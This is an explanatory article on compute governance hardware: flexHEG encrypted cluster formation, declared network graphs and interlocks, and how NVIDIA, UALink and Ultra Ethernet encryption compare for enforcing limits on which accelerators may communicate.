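# Controlling which AI accelerators may communicate: declared network graphs, approval certificates, key exchange and encryption

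## Accelerator clusters and the idea of controlling their connections

AI accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Developers of large models connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster, and the accelerators exchange data throughout a job. Because an accelerator cannot contribute to a shared job if it cannot read the data it receives, one way to control what a cluster does is to control its connections, so that only chosen accelerators can read one another's data.

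*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed public design for controlling which accelerators may connect, called encrypted cluster formation. The permitted pairs of devices are listed before the job starts, an outside body may have to approve them, and only approved devices receive the keys needed to read the traffic. The design is a proposal, but some accelerators and network cards on the market already encrypt some of the same links. They do so to keep customers' data private, not to let an outside body decide which devices may connect.

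### Why one job needs many accelerators

Training a large model takes many chips, partly because of memory. Petrie and Aarne take Meta's Llama 3 as a typical large training job. The model has 405 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 186 gigabytes of usable memory, according to SemiAnalysis' specification page, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. Five of these chips could hold the finished weights, but training needs several times more room for intermediate results. The other reason is time. Meta used 16,000 H100s, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, and the work they did in 54 days would have taken one H100 more than 2,300 years, even if it could have held the model.

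Splitting a job across accelerators creates traffic between them, and the amount depends on how the job is split. In the simplest arrangement, several groups of accelerators each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. At the end of every step, each group has its own proposed changes to the weights, and the groups must average these before any of them can begin the next step. A finer split divides the matrices inside a single layer of the model. Each accelerator then has only part of the layer's output, so the accelerators must exchange these parts at every layer, many times in each step. Mixture-of-experts models use only selected parts of the network for each token (a word or piece of a word), so each token's data must reach the accelerators that hold those parts. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

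This is why an overseer can learn more from the connections between chips than from the chips themselves. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. The main evidence of whether those multiplications belong to one enormous training run or to a thousand unrelated small jobs is how data move between devices.

The set of devices in a job can change, though. Meta's run was interrupted 466 times in those 54 days, nearly nine times a day, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Any list of permitted devices has to allow for devices that fail and drop out.

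### The networks around one rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a useful concrete case, because a whole rack of it behaves much like one machine. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, each rack has 18 compute trays and 9 trays of switches. Each compute tray holds four Blackwell GPUs, which makes 72. Four kinds of network reach them, in the division that NVIDIA's *data center architecture* uses:

| Network | What it joins | Technology | What it carries |
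|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | The 72 GPUs of one rack | NVLink, NVIDIA's own standard | GPU-to-GPU traffic within the rack |
| Scale-out | GPUs in different racks | InfiniBand or Ethernet | GPU-to-GPU traffic between racks |
| Storage, or front end | Servers, storage systems and the internet | Ethernet | Training data, saved copies of the weights |
| Management | Controllers that supervise the hardware | Ethernet | Configuration and physical monitoring |

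(The count varies with the bookkeeping. NVIDIA also gives a list of five, which separates out a second management network that shares its Ethernet with storage.)

The scale-up network is much faster than the scale-out network. According to SemiAnalysis, each GPU has 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth in each direction. The 130 terabytes per second that NVIDIA advertises for the whole rack is this bandwidth summed over 72 GPUs and both directions. For traffic to other racks, each GPU has one network interface controller, the card that connects a computer to a network, rated at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, an eighteenth of its NVLink bandwidth. Engineers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack and send between racks only data that can wait a little longer.

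Any system for controlling connections has to account for this layout. The scale-up network carries most of the traffic, so most of the encryption work would be there. A rule that covered only the network interface controllers would leave 72 GPUs free to exchange any data over NVLink. A rule that covered both GPU networks would still leave out the storage network, which carries saved copies of the weights during a normal job.

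### Keys, signatures and certificates

The proposal uses standard cryptography throughout.

A *key pair* consists of two linked numbers, a private key that a device keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Only the private key can decrypt data encrypted with the public key. One accelerator can therefore send a secret to another even if an attacker is tapping the cable between them, as long as the sender has the receiver's real public key and not an impostor's.

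A *signature* uses the same key pair in the other direction. The device computes the signature from a message and its private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one bit of the message has changed.

A *certificate* is a statement signed by a party that others trust. In most certificates, the signer confirms that a public key belongs to a particular device, which guards against impostors. Encrypted cluster formation adds an approval certificate, in which an authorised body states that named devices may communicate. Anyone who obtains the signer's private key can forge either kind, and Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorisation keys as an attack.

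Public-key operations are far too slow to encrypt hundreds of gigabytes a second. Devices therefore use them once, to exchange a short *session key*, and then encrypt the data with that key. A session key is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts, and temporary, meaning it lasts for one job or one period.

*Authenticated encryption* hides data and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The usual algorithm is AES-GCM. NVIDIA's H100 already has dedicated circuits for it on the link between the GPU and its host computer.

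In *attestation*, a device reports its identity, firmware and settings, and signs the report with a key stored in its hardware. An auditor who checks the signature has good evidence of what the device has loaded. Petrie and Aarne note that software checks of this sort can verify how someone has used hardware but cannot stop the owner from running something else. The proposal relies on being able to stop a connection by withholding its session key.

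### From the fixed set to encrypted cluster formation

An early version of the idea came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published there in January 2024, describes a "fixed set", under which an accelerator could exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of others. The researchers were looking for technical features that might exempt a chip from American export controls.

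The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, started from a different problem, which is that rival states will not accept limits on AI unless each can verify that the others keep to them. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. A memo of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), sketches a secure processor beside each accelerator that checks its work against agreed rules, in a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processors would authenticate messages to one another, perhaps by continuous group key agreement, a method for maintaining a shared secret in a group whose membership changes. An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), made encrypted connections between accelerators a separate component. It left open how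 much circuit board and power the encryption would need and how much delay it would add. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), a talk given that February, also included encrypted connections in the design.

The full report, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, followed in three parts in April 2025. The technical part, by Petrie and Aarne, contains the protocol. Each device makes its own session key and gives it to the devices it will send to, so the protocol needs no common group secret. The secure processor has become the guarantee processor, a small auditable chip that checks rules and handles keys. The casing is now the secure enclosure, which need only show tampering rather than react to it. In the version with the strongest control, everything entering or leaving the accelerator also passes through an interlock.

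### What the control is for

Petrie and Aarne list three applications of encrypted connections, the same three as in the 2024 interim report.

One reason to control these connections is to protect model weights in transit. The weights are the product of training, and anyone who copies them has the model. If accelerators encrypt what they send, an attacker who taps a cable or switch between them gets only ciphertext. The August 2024 memo goes further, describing weights that only specified devices could decrypt, wherever the files ended up. Developers have their own commercial reasons to want such protection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview volume of the April report, that demand for model security has already led chipmakers to build in hardware encryption.

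Encryption can also limit how many accelerators join one job. If only 1,000 devices receive the session keys, any others the owner connects will be unable to decrypt the data they receive. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected chip owners to worry that compulsory firmware updates would bring in ever tighter rules, and suggested that owners might keep a permanent right to fall back on a minimal set of rules. Their example of a minimal set restricts only the size of clusters.

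When the purpose is to limit a developer's cluster, the developer may be the adversary. It benefits from keeping its weights secret but loses from the limit, and it usually has the hardware in its own building. Petrie and Aarne assume that a company under domestic regulation will cheat if detection is unlikely, and that a state under a treaty will do the same with hundreds of specialists. A design that protects weights against thieves may therefore be much too weak to enforce a limit on the developer, even though the cryptography is identical.

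The remaining application is to make claims about a distributed job checkable. For example, a treaty might cap the computation that may go into one model, but no single device can measure the total. In the 2024 scheme, each secure processor records how many operations went into a result and sends that record along with the result. The next processor adds its own operations, so the record covers all the computation since training began from random numbers. Petrie and colleagues want the final claim to reveal as little as possible, for instance only that the total was below an agreed figure. The total is unreliable if somebody can edit a record as it passes between accelerators, so the receiver must be able to confirm which device sent it and that nobody changed it.

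Even when the records are honest, simple addition can count the same work twice. If accelerator A sends a result to both B and C, and D later combines their outputs, the total includes A's work once through B and again through C. The interim report lists double counting among its open research questions. Dalrymple mentions an alternative to running records, in which the processors verify a plan of the whole computation in advance and each then checks that its own accelerator is doing its assigned part.

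Two of the three applications, guarding weights and limiting the cluster, depend on secrecy, because an accelerator that could read the traffic could steal the weights or join the job. The third, making checkable claims, depends on authenticity, so the claims could still be checked if an eavesdropper read the traffic.

### The protocol in outline

Encrypted cluster formation has seven steps:

1. Before the job starts, a declared network graph lists which device may send data to which other device, with a unique identifier for each.
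2. The guarantee processor at each device reads the graph and compiles a list of the devices to which it must send.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an external governance system, which also returns an approval certificate, or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved receiver's public key and sends the results to those receivers.
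6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys that arrive, and may also check for approval to communicate with their senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

The protocol is a published design, and the prototypes that the flexHEG papers describe either concern other parts of the system or are only starting points. The August 2024 memo set a goal of "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The interim report of that month describes a proof of concept then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could refer to an existing prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use, which is a very different task from exchanging keys among thousands of devices.

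Their roadmap for a fuller system would cost between $10 million and $100 million. None of its four projects is devoted to the protocol, although the work on the guarantee processor includes the AES-GCM hardware that the protocol would need. They thought deployment was possible within two to four years of the report, between 2027 and 2029, if the parts fitted easily into modern hardware. Otherwise, it would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the functions in. The wider field is at a similar stage. Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April, and judged that the ones policy proposals invoke "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

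## Choosing the component that enforces the rule

A session key controls a connection only if the devices have no other way to exchange data. Suppose a rule lets accelerator A send to B but not to C, so A's guarantee processor shares A's session key with B and withholds it from C. If A can also send data unencrypted, through a second port or with encryption switched off, C does not need the key and the rule has no effect. A component at the point where data leaves the accelerator therefore has to encrypt or block all outgoing data.

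Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. In their strongest design, all data and instructions entering the accelerator must pass through it. They also consider cheaper components that sit beside the data path. One would plug into a spare PCIe slot (PCIe is the standard connection between the parts of a server) and read the accelerator's memory. Another is the control module, a plug-in card that supervises the server and that operators can replace without changing the motherboard. Both receive data only through other components, so a skilled attacker might be able to falsify their readings. Even with accurate readings, they could only report a forbidden transmission. That may be enough where inspectors can punish a breach afterwards, but enforcing a hard limit on cluster size requires blocking the connection.

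An interlock on the data path must keep up with the traffic, so owners may have to upgrade it as accelerators get faster. Petrie and Aarne would therefore give it as little to do as possible. It would have access to a simple part of the path, such as a buffer holding outgoing data, and would control the encryption circuits. Existing hardware would still handle routing and performance. In a version that is easier to build, the interlock only reads the buffer and another component handles encryption, but enforcing the rule then depends on that component too.

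An interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so a chip designer would have to disclose less about how the chip works, and engineers could adapt the interlock to a new chip sooner.

### Dividing the work

The interlock carries and encrypts the data. The guarantee processor decides which keys the interlock receives. The secure enclosure guards both against physical interference.

To control connections, the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock to tell when approvals expire and a secure source of random numbers to make session keys. Petrie and Aarne also want it to recheck a sample of the accelerator's arithmetic. They aim for it to match the computing power of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, about half a per cent of the chip's total. Controlling connections alone would presumably take much less.

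A small processor is easier to trust than a GPU. A rival state cannot audit a GPU whose design is secret, but it could study a small chip's published design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the logic on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, because their regular structure may make hidden additions easier to find. They also suggest giving each accelerator three guarantee processors from different makers and following the majority when they disagree. However, a single compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the accelerator.

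None of this helps if the owner can open the server and solder a wire around the interlock. How strong the secure enclosure must be depends on what the owner has promised. If the owner only has to prove what the accelerators did in the past, and inspectors can visit, the enclosure only needs to reveal tampering. Seals and round-the-clock cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, would make it hard to tamper with many accelerators unnoticed. A promise about the future, such as a lasting limit on cluster size, is harder to secure, because an owner who has decided to break it openly doesn't care if the tampering is detected. In that case, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the checks.

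One way to do this is to run a fine conductive mesh through the enclosure's walls. Sensors measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or probe breaks it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. When they detect a breach, charged capacitors send a destructive voltage through the chip. This needs no change to the accelerator's die (the piece of silicon that holds its circuits), so it would suit a retrofit.

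An enclosure can also work without a battery if the device uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key by measuring small irregularities in the mesh. Breaking the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recreate the key it needs to sign reports or decrypt its data. Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in roughly a millisecond. If the key protects only the firmware that the accelerator needs to run, an attacker who obtains that firmware once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it to get every device with a broken enclosure working again.

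No existing enclosure is ready for this job. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate the cost per device. An enclosure for accelerators would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which means passing air, liquid or a thin heat-conducting layer through a wall meant to keep probes out.

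### Five places for an interlock

Petrie and Aarne write that an interlock could be built as a block of circuits on the accelerator's die, as a chiplet (a small separate chip beside the die), as part of the accelerator's memory, or as a separate component that acts as a network relay or switch. They also propose repurposing the network interface controller, which is the easiest of these options to retrofit. The table below treats the controller and the switch separately. Its figures come from Petrie and Aarne and from the GB200 NVL72 specifications given earlier. Most of the other entries are inferences from where each component sits.

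| Place | Traffic it can control | Bandwidth it must handle | Time to deploy | Dependence on manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Every link, if all ports pass through it | About 1,000 GB/s on an H100 | 3.7 to 7.9 years | High: the accelerator designer must build it in |
| Chiplet beside the die | Every link routed through it | About the same | Probably similar | High: the designer must change the package |
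| Memory | Whatever the accelerator stores or loads | About 3,000 GB/s on an H100 | Depends on memory products still in development | High, but mostly on the memory maker |
| Network interface controller | Scale-out traffic only | 50 GB/s per GPU, each way, in a GB200 NVL72 | Shortest, because operators can swap the card | Low: another company can make it |
| Switch | Whatever crosses that switch | About 14,000 GB/s per NVLink switch tray | Depends on the switch maker | High for NVLink, lower for open standards |

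The accelerator die gives the best control but takes longest to deploy. The guarantee processor is part of the same piece of silicon, so nobody can divert chips from the supply chain before it is added. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add the changes to all leading accelerators. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the old one useless for frontier development. Even if manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the changeover would finish between late 2028 and early 2033.

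Memory is a less obvious place to enforce the rule. All leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is difficult to manufacture, and its largest suppliers are trying to add small processors to it. An interlock built into memory might therefore be easier to adapt to different brands of accelerator than one built into a GPU. But an H100 moves about three times as much data to and from memory as over NVLink. Memory requests also specify addresses rather than senders, so the interlock would presumably need another way to verify which device sent the data.

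Much of the hardware needed to enforce the rule in the network interface controller already exists. Modern controllers contain programmable processors and can encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second as data pass through. Amazon's Nitro system already uses its network cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines, and Amazon fits network cards from another maker in its NVL72 systems. But large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly to replace. A retrofitted part also needs extra protection between factory and data centre, and may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator.

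### Why a network card cannot control traffic inside a rack

In a GB200 NVL72, NVLink traffic travels between GPUs through a switch tray and never reaches a network interface controller, so the controller cannot encrypt or block it.

This also weakens rules about traffic between racks. Suppose the declared network graph lets GPU 1 in one rack send to GPU 1 in another, and permits no other pair. GPU 2 in the first rack can pass its data over NVLink to GPU 1, which can forward it to the second rack, where the receiving GPU can distribute it to its 71 neighbours. Each network card has followed the rule, yet all 144 GPUs can take part in the job, so the graph in effect controls which racks communicate rather than which GPUs. Between these two racks, the only remaining restriction is speed, because they share one connection of 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, where 72 cards would have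 given them 3,600.

Controlling whole racks may be precise enough for some purposes. If a treaty limited a cluster to 1,000 accelerators, network cards could hold it to 13 full racks (936 GPUs) or 14 (1,008). They could not enforce a limit of 50, because one rack already exceeds it. They would also be a poor basis for records of how much computation went into a model, since GPUs in the same rack could alter the records while passing them along.

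One solution is to encrypt NVLink at the accelerator. The other is to enlarge the secure enclosure to surround the whole rack, so that NVLink never leaves it and the rack counts as a single device in the graph. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures of every size, from one chip to an entire data centre, and expect large ones to be quicker to develop because they need less tailoring to a particular accelerator. However, an attacker would have to defeat only one enclosure to gain 72 GPUs, and would have more surface to attack. Hardware failures are also a problem if nobody may open the enclosure for repairs. A rack with spare accelerators could keep working after a few had failed, if the others could route around them. Such rerouting is simpler in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where accelerators pass data across a grid.

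A rack-sized enclosure would still need interlocks on every connection that leaves it, including the storage and management networks. The management connection is a serious gap in an ordinary server because technicians use it to log in to the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that gives them access to everything in the machine.

### What NVIDIA's hardware encrypts

NVIDIA encrypts links between devices as part of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. The customer's job runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's operator cannot read. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and has since added more of the links between GPUs.

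On Hopper, a single GPU can join a confidential virtual machine. For larger jobs, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs of an HGX server (NVIDIA's eight-GPU server design) and its four NVLink switches to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that this mode encrypts data between the host processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs over NVLink. According to its release announcement, NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode is generally available on H100 and H200 servers with version 12.8 or later of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and NVIDIA's attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Because the eight GPUs need no key to exchange data, withholding keys could not separate them.

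Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode that gives one confidential virtual machine up to eight GPUs and encrypts the NVLink traffic between them. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer complained that NVLink disappeared when he set up a confidential machine with eight GPUs. He was told that a later release would add the feature, and a customer then confirmed that it worked on eight B200s with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the HGX B200 and HGX B300 as supporting it.

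The limit of eight GPUs is far below the 72 in a GB200 NVL72 rack. The white paper also requires an Intel or AMD host processor with confidential computing features, whereas the rack uses NVIDIA's Grace processors. By those requirements, the rack can't use the mode at all, even though its GPUs belong to the same generation.

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its own test, NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter language model on an HGX B300 at seven levels of demand and two input lengths. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with an average of about 3.9 per cent across the 14 settings. Only two settings reached 98 per cent of normal throughput. NVIDIA attributes the loss to the overhead of submitting work securely and to slower transfers between the host processor and the GPU, not to NVLink, for which Blackwell has dedicated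 encryption circuits. The test covered inference, in which a finished model answers requests, but not training.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, is supposed to remove the eight-GPU limit. In its report on the announcement at the CES 2026 trade show, VentureBeat wrote that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "encrypts every bus" across the rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the connections between them, and lists Rubin among its supported platforms. It promises "near-unencrypted" speed at rack scale but gives no measurements of the rack on its product page. If the rack works as described, NVLink encryption will cover every GPU that an NVLink rule would need to cover. Traffic between racks will still need separate protection.

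Wider coverage does not make any of these systems an interlock, because the operator can leave the protection off, as NVIDIA did to get the baseline for its own test. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that the Hopper and Blackwell modes are not meant to defend against "sophisticated physical attacks." The modes are meant to stop basic attacks, such as a probe on the connection between processor and GPU, but an owner with the hardware in its own building could attempt much more.

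The modes also keep out a different party from the one that a limit on clusters would target. NVIDIA's newer "bare-metal" option lets AI laboratories protect their models from the infrastructure provider on dedicated machines. The laboratory, whose cluster the limit would restrict, operates and verifies the environment itself.

Even so, Blackwell already contains much of what an interlock on the die would need. It has encryption circuits for NVLink, and Petrie and Aarne cite reports that NVIDIA puts between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU. They suggest that new firmware could make an accelerator stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. Firmware could also block a link's keys from loading without an approval certificate, though they don't spell this out for NVLink. This would be much quicker than designing a new chip,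 but it would require trusting NVIDIA, which would have to write or at least sign the firmware for a chip that outsiders cannot fully inspect. It would also be open to a known physical attack in which a sudden change in voltage during the signature check makes an unprotected chip accept unauthorised firmware.

### UALink and its virtual pods

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink whose backers include AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The UALink Consortium supplies its *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025) under an evaluation agreement. It also publishes an open summary, *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*, by Kalyanasundharam, an AMD engineer who co-chairs the consortium's technical task force.

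The standard's security feature, UALinkSec, encrypts data from one accelerator to another, so the switch between them can forward the traffic but not read it. It covers both requests to read or write another accelerator's memory and the responses. On systems with confidential computing, the customer's own protected environment configures UALinkSec, which protects the customer's data from other customers and from the infrastructure provider.

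Synopsys, which sells UALink circuit designs to chipmakers, describes encryption in UALinkSec as mandatory and authentication as optional. This seems to mean that encryption is mandatory only when UALinkSec is turned on, because Kalyanasundharam writes that UALinkSec gives confidentiality "when enabled". Without authentication, an unapproved device still could not read the data, but the receiver could no longer rely on records of how much computation went into a result.

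Synopsys also advertises a fail-safe that protects data when nobody has loaded any keys. An interlock would need a similar fail-safe, so that a missing key stops the connection instead of letting data through unencrypted.

A separate feature of UALink controls which accelerators can reach each other. In a pod, up to 1,024 accelerators share a set of switches, and each accelerator has its own port on every switch. The operator can divide a pod into "virtual pods" by sorting each switch's ports into non-overlapping groups. The switch then carries data only between ports in the same group. This restriction uses no cryptography and depends entirely on the switches and their settings.

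Virtual pods are less precise than a declared network graph. A graph can allow accelerator A to send to B, and B to C, without allowing A to send to C. A virtual pod containing all three would let every pair communicate in both directions. A virtual pod's boundaries are also easy to change, because an operator can reconfigure one without affecting the rest (UALink Consortium, 2025). This is convenient in a shared data centre, but whoever controls the management software could probably use it to merge two virtual pods. The UALink standard does not cover communication between pods, so a rule for the whole cluster would need further controls on the scale-out network.

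UALink was slow to become a product. The consortium released version 2.0 on 7 April 2026 (Converge Digest, *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance*, 2026), and *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA’s Grip on AI Interconnects* reported that no hardware for version 1.0 had reached the market by then. The new version lets switches do some of the computation, such as combining results from several accelerators, which is hard if the switch cannot decrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to make each such switch a device in the scheme, with its own keys.

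### Ultra Ethernet's secure domains

Ultra Ethernet is a version of Ethernet for AI clusters and supercomputers, and its security layer protects traffic on the scale-out network. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published the specification in June 2025 and reached version 1.0.3 in July 2026 (*UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes*, 2026).

Older standards fit large clusters less well. MACsec, for example, mainly protects the connection from one port to the next, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains. A switch between two such connections decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so whoever controls the switch can read all the data passing through it. Ultra Ethernet instead encrypts data between endpoints, which are addresses within the network interface controllers.

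Two kinds of grouping, jobs and secure domains, determine which endpoints can communicate. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* explains that each endpoint belongs to one job and can interact only with endpoints that share its job number. A trusted service on the network creates and ends jobs. Members of a secure domain share a group key. A domain may contain one or more jobs, and the specification has procedures for endpoints to join, leave and rejoin a domain, and for changing the keys.

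A shared key is simple to manage but doesn't protect members from each other. heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* notes that each member of a domain trusts all the others. In encrypted cluster formation, by contrast, each device has its own sender key, so a compromised device can expose only the traffic of senders whose keys it holds.

The Ultra Ethernet specification defines packet formats both with and without encryption, so a network can run unencrypted, although Heise online describes every connection as encrypted by default. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Complete Layer (UET-TSS-IP-369)*, a circuit design for network chips, marks a packet for dropping if the circuit cannot carry out the security operation, but it also has a bypass mode that lets packets through unchanged.

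Of the systems on sale or in published standards described here, Ultra Ethernet is organised most like encrypted cluster formation. It has a membership list, a procedure for admitting endpoints, and keys that only members hold. An outside body might approve membership by supervising the service that creates jobs. However, the owner could avoid this approval by using ordinary Ethernet, and the network card would not control NVLink or UALink traffic within a rack.

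### Who holds the keys and who chooses the pairs

NVIDIA's confidential computing modes, UALinkSec and Ultra Ethernet security protect a tenant's data from outsiders, from other tenants and in some cases from the company that runs the servers. They do not by themselves enforce an outside body's rule on the hardware's owner, because the owner or the tenant can choose which devices to connect and can run the hardware without the protection. Using any of them for enforcement would require making encryption compulsory, giving the outside body control over the release of keys and protecting the hardware from its owner.

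The last row of the table shows the proposed protocol for comparison. The entries on who chooses the pairs are partly inferred, because the makers describe the controls but do not always say who operates them.

| System | Links it encrypts | Who holds the keys | Who chooses the permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Host processor to GPU, but not NVLink | The tenant's virtual machine and the GPUs | The server's operator, who assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine |
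| Blackwell HGX | Host processor to GPU, and NVLink among up to eight GPUs | The tenant's virtual machine and the GPUs | The server's operator, who assigns GPUs to the virtual machine |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Links among 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, as announced | NVIDIA does not specify on its product page | Whoever operates the rack, which may be the AI laboratory itself |
| UALinkSec | Accelerator to accelerator within a pod, when enabled | The accelerators, as the tenant's protected environment configures them | The pod's operator, by setting virtual pods at the switches |
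| Ultra Ethernet security | Endpoint to endpoint on the scale-out network, when enabled | Every member of the secure domain | The operator, through the service that creates jobs and through domain membership |
| Encrypted cluster formation (proposed) | Everything that passes through the interlock | The sender's guarantee processor and those of its permitted receivers | Whoever declares the graph, subject to an outside body's approval where the rules require it |

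## Declaring which devices may communicate

Encrypted cluster formation begins with the declared network graph, which is a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between some of them. The points are the set V of device IDs, and the arrows are the set E of ordered pairs (u, v) for which device u may send data to device v. Sending data back from v to u requires the separate pair (v, u). A cluster of n devices has n(n − 1) possible pairs, and E can be any subset of them.

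Two devices can communicate only if their pair is in E, the list of permitted pairs, because each sender withholds its session key from any device it isn't paired with there. If the operator forgets to list a pair, part of the job fails and somebody notices. With a list of forbidden pairs, a forgotten entry would leave a connection open, which would be harder to notice.

### How each device uses the graph

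Each guarantee processor finds the pairs in E that include its device's ID. In pairs that begin with that ID, the second ID identifies a receiver. In pairs that end with it, the first ID identifies a sender whose key the processor should expect.

If all 16,000 GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 run could send to one another, E would contain 16,000 × 15,999 pairs, or about 256 million. Listing them all at eight bytes per ID would take roughly 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for a small auditable processor to read. A practical format would probably name groups whose members may all send to one another, and list single pairs only as additions. The same 16,000 IDs would then fit in 128 kilobytes.

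All the devices need to hold the same graph. Suppose a rule limits clusters to four accelerators, and an operator wires eight in a line, D1 to D8, each exchanging data with its neighbours. The operator gives D2 a graph of only D1, D2 and D3, gives D3 a graph of only D2, D3 and D4, and so on. Each guarantee processor then checks a graph of two or three devices, which is within the limit, so none of them blocks communication in the real cluster of eight.

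The protocol's seven steps don't check for this, but a simple check would work. Each guarantee processor would compute a hash of its graph, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and send it with its session key. The receiver would load the key only if the hash matched its own, so D3 would reject D2's key. Because every link would get this check, any devices that data can pass between would have to hold the same graph, unless someone had compromised a guarantee processor. The file would have to list its pairs in a standard order, or two copies of the same graph could produce different hashes. An outside body that approves the graph could also sign the hash.

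A shared graph also lets a guarantee processor work out the size of the whole cluster, even though it monitors only its own traffic. This helps with a problem that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) raise about enforcing limits in hardware in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A server's host processor has information about its own connections but may have none about the rest of the cluster, and network cards and switches receive information only about directly attached devices. Cluster management software has information about the whole cluster, but they doubt that it could enforce a limit without giving the operator inexpensive ways to tamper with it.

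### An example with eight devices

Suppose four accelerators, A1 to A4, train a model, and four others, B1 to B4, use it to answer users' requests. Within each group, every device may send data to every other. A4 may also send data to B1, so that it can deliver updated weights, but no B device may send data to an A device.

| Sender | Permitted receivers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, A4 | 3 |
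| A2 | A1, A3, A4 | 3 |
| A3 | A1, A2, A4 | 3 |
| A4 | A1, A2, A3, B1 | 4 |
| B1 | B2, B3, B4 | 3 |
| B2 | B1, B3, B4 | 3 |
| B3 | B1, B2, B4 | 3 |
| B4 | B1, B2, B3 | 3 |

The graph therefore permits 25 of the 56 possible pairs. Of the 31 it leaves out, 15 run from A to B and 16 from B to A.

The 15 missing pairs from A to B rule out direct transfers, but information can still pass through other devices. A1 may not send to B3, but it may send to A4, which may send to B1, which may send to B3. A similar route leads from every A device to every B device. Information can therefore flow between 40 of the 56 pairs: 12 within A, 12 within B and all 16 from A to B. Only the 16 pairs from B to A are fully blocked.

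This can happen without anyone acting deceptively. When accelerators average their proposed changes to a model, each ends up with numbers that depend on the work of all of them. If A4 sends the average to B1, it passes on information from A1, A2 and A3 without copying any of their messages. A rule based on checking for copied messages would not detect this.

Limiting who can learn what therefore also means limiting forwarding, and to do that the guarantee processor at A4 needs some information about how A4 produced the data it is sending. Petrie and Aarne describe a method in which developers declare the computation itself, as what they call a compute graph, and the hardware checks the declaration. Unlike the network graph, which records devices, the compute graph records calculations. Petrie and Aarne also consider making the hardware available only through a software framework with a limited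 set of functions, which could exclude those that break the rules.

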